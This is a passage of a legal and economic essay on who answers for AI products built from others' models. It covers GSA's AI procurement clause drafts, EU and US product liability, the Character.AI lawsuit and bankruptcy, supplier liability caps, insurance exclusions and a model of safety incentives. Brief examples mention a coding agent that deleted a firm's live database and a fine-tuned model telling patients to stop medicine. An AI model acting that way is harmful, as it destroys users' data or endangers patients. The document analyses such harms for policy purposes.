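The March draft called the companies behind the AI "Service Providers", which "may or may not be subcontractors", and made the prime contractor responsible for their compliance either way. A building contractor answers for firms that it or its subcontractors hired. GSA's wording could have made a contractor that downloaded an open-weight model under a public licence answer for the model's developer, even if the developer had never heard of the contractor.

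The draft also overrode any conflicting commercial terms, including the Service Provider's own. But GSA had no contract with the Service Provider, so it could enforce this only against the prime contractor. The contractor would owe the government much more than the model developer owed the contractor under its standard terms. GSA's contracts usually include the vendor's standard licence terms, but the March draft did not mention them, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

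Under the draft, the agency and the contractor could agree to change many terms for a particular order, but not the contractor's responsibility for Service Providers.

The draft's rules on changes were closer to those in a building contract. A contractor had to give 30 days' notice before adding a Service Provider or materially changing one. When replacing a model, it also had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. Two pharmacists could finish one round of the acceptance test on missing doses in 30 calendar days, but not in 15.

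One proposed term would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or Service Provider's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) points out that the term would still have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is running, if they went beyond what the law requires. Read literally, it might have covered a filter that blocks any dose missing from the transcript. The prime contractor would then have had to answer for the model's output without one of its best means of controlling it. GSA dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals in June.

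### Four roles in June

The June draft, which GSA published for comment as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), replaced the Service Provider with four roles: the developer of a model, the operator of the system, the integrator that assembled it, and a more narrowly defined service provider. The prime contractor had to pass a different set of terms to each. As in the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, each company's duties depended on its part in the product, but the prime contractor still had to get every company to accept them.

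The June draft gave model developers more suitable duties, but these do not help if the developers never sign the terms. The terms had to reach companies that might not be party to the prime contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Pullin and colleagues added that some of these companies might not even know they were supporting a federal contract.

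The contractor also had to tell the agency which models it used and which companies filled the four roles. If the contract set no date, the contractor had 120 days from starting work to do so, according to PolicyRisk's automated summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). By then an agency might already depend on the system, whereas a building owner learns the names of the main subcontractors in time to object.

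The June draft was more favorable to contractors in some ways. It capped the cost of shutting a system down, protected trade secrets, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to correct a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But it also changed contractors' duty from making efforts towards political neutrality to ensuring it. The government could test for neutrality at any time with its own benchmarks, and had to reveal the benchmarks only if it took action against the contractor for bias.

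Keeping test questions secret is reasonable because it stops a supplier from preparing its model for them. The hospital's sample specification also keeps its recordings secret, but it defines what counts as an error and sets a limit on how many are allowed. A contractor that doesn't know how the government scores neutrality can't put the standard into a subcontract or test a model against it before bidding.

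### Suppliers that will not accept the terms

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August 3 deadline. The most detailed account of the prime contractor's difficulty came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that several requirements assumed the contractor owned and operated the model, whereas most contractors only build it into a system or use it. It added that these contractors could not stop a commercial model supplier's staff from reviewing content, or make the supplier disclose as much about the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted.

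The draft also required a contractor to certify within 30 days of winning a contract whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws. Model suppliers typically do not share this information with their customers. The association argued that giving the clause precedence over all other terms would not help a contractor get the information and would only make the contractor liable for not having it.

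The association asked for a safe harbour under which a contractor would not be liable if it failed to comply because a commercial model supplier had refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. Where a duty depended on information or promises from such a supplier, the contractor would have to make only commercially reasonable efforts.

The request resembles the reasoning in *Richardson*, the case about defective concrete columns, but a contractor that sells AI to the government usually picks the model itself. A broad safe harbour would protect it even if it passed over a cooperative supplier for a cheaper one that refused to sign anything. It would be fairer to require the contractor to tell the agency before the award which terms its supplier rejected. The agency could then accept the gap, pay for a different model or choose another bidder.

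Palantir, whose software lets agencies run other companies' models, objected to any responsibility for models it does not control. It called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and asked GSA to withdraw the clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule.

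Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models as well as making chips, argued that the June draft placed duties on publishers that might never receive any government data. An open publisher could not meet those terms, so contractors would have to exclude its models. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, also called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

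Nvidia submitted a July letter it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The letter defended open-weight models partly on the grounds that outsiders can inspect them, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Both objections have some merit, but GSA could not fully accept both. If neither the platform company nor the publisher answered for an open-weight model, the government could hold nobody responsible when it failed. To choose between them, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under that principle, the duties would fall on the company that runs the model on government data, in many cases a company like Palantir.

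### What the final clause requires

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. The final clause has no supplier roles. It defines a subcontractor as any firm that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and that processes, transmits or handles government data. The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model processing that data.

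This affects hosted and open-weight models very differently. The developer of a hosted model receives the government's text on its own servers, so it probably counts as a subcontractor even if the prime contractor signed up online under standard terms. If the developer refuses the flow-down clause, the prime contractor has to find another model or give up the sale. The developer of an open-weight model normally sees no government data if the prime contractor runs the model itself. The prime contractor then doesn't need a flow-down clause, but it also has no promise from the developer.

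The final clause also exempts prime contractors from passing on the foreign ownership and control requirements for open-source components and for "fully open" models, whose design, weights, code and datasets are all available for public inspection. The exemption does not cover "open-weight" models, which publish their weights but not the corresponding training code and data.

The distinction makes sense as a rule about inspection, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model came to behave as it does, while they can learn much less about this from weights alone. However, few developers of well-known models publish all their training data, so the exception will probably help few contractors. If a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no subcontractor to receive the foreign-control terms, so the contractor would have to check the model's origin itself.

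The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but it need only use "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. Wiley lists the evidence the contractor needs, including the flow-down clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. The contractor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours.

"Best efforts" may demand more work than the June draft's "due diligence", but both phrases concern how carefully the contractor acts, whereas the March draft made the contractor answer for the result. Suppose a contractor checks a model developer thoroughly and gets a written promise to limit access to government data, but the developer lets support staff read more than they need. The contractor can argue that it used its best efforts. The agency can reply that the contractor was responsible for implementing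 the clause and that the clause was violated. The clause is too new for courts to have settled which side is right.

The 25 percent cap can also greatly reduce the contractor's risk. Suppose a $40 million contract includes a $2 million order for an AI system. Under the June draft, a contracting officer could have set the cap at 10 percent of the contract's value, leaving the contractor responsible for up to $4 million in shutdown costs. The final limit is 25 percent of the order, or $500,000. The cap applies to the cost of shutting the system down, not to losses caused by a wrong answer.

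### Duties about data and duties about behaviour

The clause is mainly about data, and its title has reflected that since June. Both drafts gave the government ownership of its data, barred suppliers from training their models on it, limited who could read it, and required suppliers to keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. The final version allows hosting, support and security firms only as much access as the contract requires.

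These duties suit the prime contractor's rule fairly well because a contractor can specify them. Whether a supplier deleted the data is a yes-or-no question, and access logs can show who read the data. A model developer can make the same promise to every government contractor without knowing what each product is for.

The duties covering the model's behaviour are weaker. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government can test the model for truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and can suspend its use at any time. The contractor must give notice of any material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the output less truthful. None of these terms sets an acceptable error rate.

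Suppose a veterans' hospital buys the note-writing assistant under this clause. If the hosted model invents a dose, the hospital can argue that the model should have acknowledged missing information. The builder can reply that it made reasonable efforts, or that this requirement covers requests for facts and analysis, not drafting a note. If the fine-tuner weakens a safeguard during the contract, the hospital should get notice within seven days, but only if someone has detected the damage. The cut-off transcript and the outdated maximum dose involve no misuse of government data, so the hospital would need its own specification to cover them.

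Much of the public argument about behaviour concerned political neutrality. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts included them. Four civil-society groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, raised those requirements as a main concern in a joint letter on the June draft.

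The final clause drops the list of principles, although contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change and calls the old requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objects that the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content", and she is not sure what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could use even the milder wording on accuracy to pressure a vendor, but he considers the final version much less open to political abuse.

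These objections concern the vague specification as well as the politics. A prime contractor that answers for a supplier's model needs to know what the customer would reject, and "ideological content" is an even vaguer standard than "good quality" would be in a roofing contract.

### Whether the clause has reached existing contracts

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use it immediately and required it in new contracts from October 19, 2026. They may also add it to existing contracts. A formal rule with another round of public comments is supposed to follow, but GSA has not set a date.

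The larger change would come through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's collection of long-term contracts for commercial products and services. GSA periodically updates the standard terms in a "refresh" and sends existing contractors a mass modification to sign. In April, when GSA was expected to add the AI clause in Refresh 32, the law firm Bradley (2026) warned that contractors would have 60 days to accept or risk losing their contracts. GSA later moved the clause to Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6.

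It is unclear whether GSA kept to that date. The law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*, reported in the autumn that the clause was in effect and that GSA planned the refresh for November. Refresh 33 had already been late. Even if GSA sent the modification on November 6 and allowed the same 60 days, contractors would have until January 5, 2027 to accept it. Many existing contracts therefore probably did not contain the clause in early December, and there has been little time to enforce it.

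Private buyers may borrow from it sooner. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends copying the combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. The hospital would benefit from all three. But Zava acknowledges that a private buyer may not have GSA's bargaining power.

### A supplier that keeps its own conditions

Even the government could not get every supplier to accept its terms. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Soon afterwards, GSA published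 its March draft, which made a similar demand for any lawful use.

The dispute matters to prime contractors because agencies sometimes buy models through them. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would make Claude available to US defence and intelligence agencies within Palantir's software. If a developer restricts how customers may use its model, a contractor in Palantir's position cannot safely promise an agency that it may use the model for any lawful purpose. The contractor can persuade the developer to waive the restrictions, pass them on to the agency or use a different model.

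The customer may also remove the supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and US law on such risks lets an agency direct a prime contractor to exclude a company from its subcontracts. A contractor that had built its product around Claude would have to adapt the product to another model and repeat its acceptance tests, so it would want the price adjustment that a building contractor gets when the owner rejects a capable subcontractor.

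Courts have reached different results on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

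The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That same ability is the main reason for holding developers responsible for their models' faults. If a customer objects to a developer having this ability, a prime contractor could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

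## Whom an injured person can sue and who pays in the end

A patient injured by taking a dose that the hospital's AI assistant made up had no say in the contracts between the product's builder, the fine-tuner and the model's developer. The patient mainly needs to find one of them that can pay.

The law can let an injured patient collect the whole loss from the builder and let the builder then recover part of it from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. Lawmakers therefore do not have to choose between the builder and the developer. The patient is protected if at least one of the companies can pay, but the final division often depends on supply contracts that the patient never sees.

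### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has long applied this rule to defective products, and it will clearly cover software placed on the market from December 9, 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, lists software among products, and its preamble includes software that customers install and software they use over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has no separate liability regime for AI, and Stanciuc found EU lawmakers split over creating one.

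A manufacturer is liable under the directive even if it took every reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The company that built the hospital's assistant is its manufacturer, because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. It is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The patient could therefore sue the builder, the developer of the hosted model or both over the invented dose. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue whoever imported the model into the EU or represents the developer there.

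A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. One example in the preamble is live traffic data in a navigation system, and the assistant relies on the drug database in a similar way. The database company could be liable for the outdated maximum dose, although it might argue that information itself is not a product under the preamble.

The patient does not have to work out which component failed before suing. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and must presume a defect if the builder does not comply. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions. What they owe the patient is not reduced because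 the doctor signed the note without reading it. Only fault by the patient, or by someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce that amount.

Suppliers gain little by staying hidden, because the patient's three years to sue start only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

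Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people even if they were not at fault, but not for lost money. PocketOS, the firm whose coding agent deleted its live database, would get nothing under these rules because it used the data for business. Whether the hospital can recover its own costs, such as correcting thousands of notes, depends on its contract with the builder.

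### Defences for the maker of a component

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This is similar to the American rule in *Spearin*, under which a contractor is not responsible for the customer's faulty plans.

The defence would help the hosted model's developer if the builder's note template sent incomplete notes back to the model with an instruction to complete them. The developer could blame the template, which is part of the assistant's design. The patient could reply that a safe model leaves a missing dose blank even when instructed to fill it in. If the court found both the model and the template defective, the patient could collect the whole loss from either the developer or the builder.

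Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. Countries may restrict this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defence would hardly excuse an invented dose, because developers have known for years that their models produce made-up facts. It is more likely to matter for a new kind of failure.

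The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer's program fails inside the assistant, the builder is liable, not the volunteer. The exemption probably does not cover a company that gives a model away to attract customers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks it probably would not cover even a free tool on a small firm's website.

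### Updates and fine-tuned models

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the product was probably not defective when it went on sale. That defence does not work for defects caused by software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if these are within the manufacturer's control. The directive defines control to include being able to supply updates.

The developer of a hosted model remains liable for defects it introduces later, and the builder cannot avoid liability by arguing that the assistant worked well when the hospital bought it. If a server fault like Anthropic's in 2025 put a wrong dose into a note, the patient could probably sue both the developer and the builder, even if the builder did not know about the change.

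A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer. If product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

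This test fits fine-tuning much better than the European Commission's guideline on compute. The hospital's fine-tuner used very little compute, but its version of the model began telling patients to stop taking their medicine, which looks like a new hazard. If the original developer had foreseen such a change in its risk assessment, the fine-tuner might not meet the first part of the test. The fine-tuner would probably still be liable as the maker of a defective component, since it developed the version that the builder used.

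Someone who modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. If a car's steering fails, a garage that replaced the brakes can try to prove that its work did not affect the steering. But fine-tuning can change numbers throughout a model, so no part is obviously untouched. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model made the same mistake.

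It is less clear whether the original developer of an open-weight model is liable for what a fine-tuner does to it. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and open licences typically permit retraining. A literal reading could make the developer liable for changes by strangers. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to other companies' additions merely by making them technically possible or failing to prohibit them. But written permission to modify a model goes further than either of these, so the courts will have to decide.

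The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market when the new ones start to apply. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update or substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules. If a hospital bought the assistant in November 2026 and the builder moved it to a new model in January 2027, the new rules could apply from then on.

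### Countries that have not passed the law

Each EU country has to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had prepared drafts, and seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken early steps without publishing a draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

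Germany has since caught up. Its parliament voted on the bill on October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and Januschewsky reports that it passed and appeared in the official gazette on October 27. Austria finished consulting on a draft on November 12 but had no government bill before parliament on December 4, so it will almost certainly be late.

The delay matters because directives bind governments, not private companies, so a patient in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive against the builder. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but neither is as good as being able to sue the builder under a clear rule.

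### The American rule for component makers

In the US, the usual starting point is section 5 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998. It makes the maker of a component liable in two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The component's maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

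Otherwise, a company that makes a non-defective component is not liable for harm caused by the product that someone else builds with it. The company does not have to study every customer's design, which would be impractical if it sells the same part to thousands of manufacturers.

A dispute over jaw implants shows how this can leave patients with no one to sue. A company called Vitek made the implants partly from Teflon, which it bought from DuPont. The implants broke apart in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. The patients sued DuPont, which had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial uses and that Vitek would have to judge for itself whether Teflon was suitable for medical ones. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, reasoning that Teflon was a safe material with many uses and that Vitek had designed the implant.

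DuPont won, but its legal defense was expensive, and some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials and parts from most of these lawsuits. Under one exception, a supplier could still be liable if its materials did not meet the requirements in the supply contract.

A model developer would like a court to treat its model like DuPont's Teflon. Both are general-purpose, and their makers told customers to judge suitability for themselves. The comparison is weaker when a model invents a dose. Teflon had the properties DuPont said it had, and the harm came from putting it in a joint that grinds. A model that fills in missing facts may do so in any product, so the patient has a better argument that the component itself is defective. The patient still needs a standard for how often a model may invent facts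 before it counts as defective, and no such standard exists.

### The lawsuit against Character.AI and Google

An American court came close to deciding these questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

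Character.AI's founders had developed language models at Google before they started the company. The complaint alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Such participation would satisfy part of section 5's second test. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including the claim against Google as a component maker. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The companies had also argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output as speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage" (quoted in Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*).

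The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose.

The ruling is a limited precedent. At that stage the judge had to assume that the complaint was true. She did not decide whether Google had supplied a component, whether the component was defective or whether the app had caused the death. The complaint also described an unusually close relationship between the two companies. A developer that rents its model to thousands of builders on standard terms could argue that it took no part in designing their products, although it would still be liable for a model that was itself defective.

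No one decided how the companies would have divided the damages, either. Hilbert lists "who owes what share" as one of four gaps in US law on AI harms. In Florida, the split affects the victim as well as the companies, because the state has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence and product claims. If a jury had assigned 70 percent of the fault to Character.AI and 30 percent to Google, Garcia could have collected only 30 percent of her damages from Google and would have had to get the rest from Character.AI.

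### When the product's seller goes bankrupt

Character.AI's parent, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

Character.ai's bankruptcy seems to have had causes besides lawsuits. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and Law360 reports that the company also blamed high development costs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions revenue trouble as well as several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

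A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims usually get paid only after lenders that hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy itself, and they share what remains with the other creditors. Suppose a company's assets sell for $50 million, lenders and costs take $38 million, and the remaining claims total $60 million. Each remaining creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim gets $1 million.

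The company's new owner may not have to make up the difference. Character Technologies asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could then run the same app without taking on liability for harm the app caused before the sale. CBS News reports that Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to the company's intellectual property. The court scheduled an auction for December 1 and a sale hearing for December 3 and 4.

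Character.AI had looked much richer not long before its bankruptcy. In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, Siegler (2026) recalls that Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the company in August 2024. He adds that Disney hired the company's chief executive a month before the bankruptcy, and that many of its technical staff went with him. Such deals can leave less money for injured people even if they were not meant to avoid claims. A software company's value lies largely in its staff and technology, which can quickly move to another company without the injury claims moving too.

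If only the seller were liable and it could not pay every claim in full, later victims would get only a share of whatever money remained. The European directive reduces this risk by making component makers liable too. If every liable company is insolvent or has closed down, a country may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money, but the directive does not require it to.

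### What the supply contracts let a builder recover

Under the directive, a company that has compensated the patient can claim money back from the other companies liable for the same damage. National law determines how much it can recover. The directive bans contract terms that limit what a company owes the injured person, but not terms that limit what companies owe each other, which are common.

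The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms from that period had a similar limit. A builder that pays a developer €100,000 a year can therefore recover about €100,000, whether the model injured one patient or 50. A builder that uses an open-weight model has even less recourse. The Apache 2.0 licence, which is common for these models, supplies the model "as is" and excludes nearly all liability for damages.

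TermScout, a firm that analyses contracts, found that 88 percent of AI vendors' contracts capped the vendor's liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's, according to a 2025 article by the lawyer Olga Mack for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre. The figures cover AI vendors in general, not only model developers, and a cap could be high or low. Still, they suggest that the large developers' terms are fairly typical.

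Some terms instead shift the cost from the model's developer to the application's builder. OpenAI's agreement requires the builder to cover outsiders' claims over its application, so a patient could win a lawsuit against OpenAI, which could then recover the money from the builder. This is almost the reverse of a construction contract, under which the company that did the faulty work normally pays in the end.

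Courts may not enforce all of these terms. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms even when both sides are businesses. The builder could also argue from the directive, which allows a manufacturer to waive its right of recourse against a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. That provision would be unnecessary if waivers were always valid, so perhaps large suppliers cannot rely on them. A large developer would reply that the directive leaves recourse to national law, and that a cap is not a waiver. Builders should not count on this argument until a court has accepted it.

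### Dividing a €4 million loss

Suppose a fine-tuner retrains the hosted model for the builder of the hospital's assistant, and the model then invents doses more often. The builder sells the assistant without a check that compares doses with the transcript. Several patients suffer serious injuries, and a court awards them €4 million in total. It attributes 50 percent of the loss (€2 million) to the model's developer, 30 percent (€1.2 million) to the fine-tuner and 20 percent (€0.8 million) to the builder.

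The patients sue the builder, because its name is on the product, and it pays the full €4 million. If it could recover everything the others owed, it would be left with its own €0.8 million. But the developer's terms cap the builder's claim at €100,000. The fine-tuner pays its €1.2 million, and the builder bears the rest:

€4 million − €1.2 million − €0.1 million = €2.7 million

The least responsible company bears 67.5 percent of the cost, while the most responsible bears 2.5 percent. If the fine-tuner is a small enterprise and the builder has waived recourse against it, the builder bears €3.9 million.

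Now suppose the builder has only €1 million. If it is the only company liable to the patients, they receive €1 million and are left €3 million short. An administrator handling the builder's bankruptcy might still collect the €1.3 million that the suppliers owe under their contracts. Even if all of that went to the patients, which is unlikely, they would still be €1.7 million short.

Under joint and several liability, the patients collect €1 million from the builder and the other €3 million from the developer. The developer cannot use the cap against them, because they never agreed to it. The fine-tuner then owes €1.2 million to the companies that overpaid, €1 million to the developer and €0.2 million to the builder, so each company ends up bearing its own share.

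| Situation (€ million) | Patients receive | Developer bears | Fine-tuner bears | Builder bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder pays everything and has full recourse | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Builder pays everything; its claim on the developer is capped | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Builder has only €1 million and is the sole company liable | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Builder has only €1 million; all three are jointly and severally liable | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
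| The same, but the fine-tuner has no money | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The developer is much better off when the builder can pay the whole award, because the cap then leaves the builder bearing nearly all of the developer's share. If the builder runs out of money, the patients go to the developer directly. They could sue the developer first in either case, but a solvent builder might then have to reimburse it under the clause on outsiders' claims.

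The last row of the table shows the main objection to joint and several liability. The developer was half responsible but pays three quarters of the loss, because the fine-tuner is insolvent and the builder has spent all it had. A large developer could face many such bills because of customers it barely knows. Under a rule like Florida's, the developer would pay only its own €2 million. The builder could still afford its €0.8 million, but the patients would not recover the fine-tuner's €1.2 million.

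When a company cannot pay its share of the damages, somebody else has to bear it, and the patients are in the worst position to do so. They did not choose the fine-tuner and could not have checked its finances. The developer can at least limit its exposure by requiring customers in risky fields to carry insurance.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Other industries usually rely on insurance to deal with companies that cannot pay. On large building jobs, the owner normally requires the contractor to carry liability insurance. Many owners also require a performance bond, under which another company pays to complete the work if the contractor fails. If the hospital's builder had a €3 million policy as well as its own €1 million, the patients would be paid in full even if nobody else were liable.

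Such a policy may not cover an AI product. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. One version is for policies that cover products. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, to go in other kinds of business policies. Because these exclusions are optional, their existence does not show how many builders have lost cover.

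European companies may also have gaps in their insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave businesses with risks that their current policies do not cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the directive's wider scope, which includes software, lost data and psychological injury. The European Commission has to report on the availability of product liability insurance, but not until December 2030.

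Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a company called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. These insurers generally want to test a system before they cover it, which is harder if its main component is a hosted model that can change during the policy.

General-purpose models can expose insurers to many claims at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can cover thousands of houses and predict its yearly claims fairly well. If it covers 1,000 companies whose products all use the same hosted model, one bad update could produce claims from every one of them in the same week. The insurer can respond by charging more, limiting the total it will pay or excluding AI altogether.

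A hospital that wants the protection a building owner gets should therefore read the product builder's insurance policy, including the exclusions. A certificate of insurance usually shows the amount of cover but may not show that the policy excludes the product the hospital is buying.

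## Whether making the prime contractor responsible makes products safer

Supporters of the prime contractor's rule expect it to prevent injuries, because a builder that has to pay for wrong doses should test more and choose its suppliers more carefully. But other companies also affect the safety of the hospital's assistant. If the model's developer does less because the builder is doing more, the assistant may end up no safer.

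### A developer, a builder and a minimum standard

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out when this could happen. Their economic model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts the model for a particular use, like the builder in the hospital example. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the builder, both or neither. The two companies then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer decides how much safety to put into its model, and the builder decides how much to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company maximises its own profit. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

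In the simplest version, with invented dollar amounts, each point of safety brings in $10,000, which the companies split equally. Adding *s* points costs a company $100 × *s*², so each point costs more than the last. Ten points cost $10,000, and twenty cost $40,000.

Without any rule, each company adds safety until the next point would cost more than its $5,000 share of the revenue. Both stop at 25 points, so the product has 50.

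Now suppose the regulator requires the builder's product to have at least 49 points and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer adds no safety, the builder has to add all 49 points, which costs $240,100. Its half of the revenue is $245,000, so it still makes a small profit. The developer keeps its entire $245,000. The product has 49 points instead of 50, even though the builder has nearly doubled its effort.

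Before the rule, the developer would have lost $5,000 in revenue for each point it left out, because the builder would have added 25 points whatever the developer did. The minimum standard forces the builder to make up the missing points.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Builder adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
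| 30 for the builder | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| 38 for the builder | 0 | 38 | 38 | $190,000 | $45,600 |
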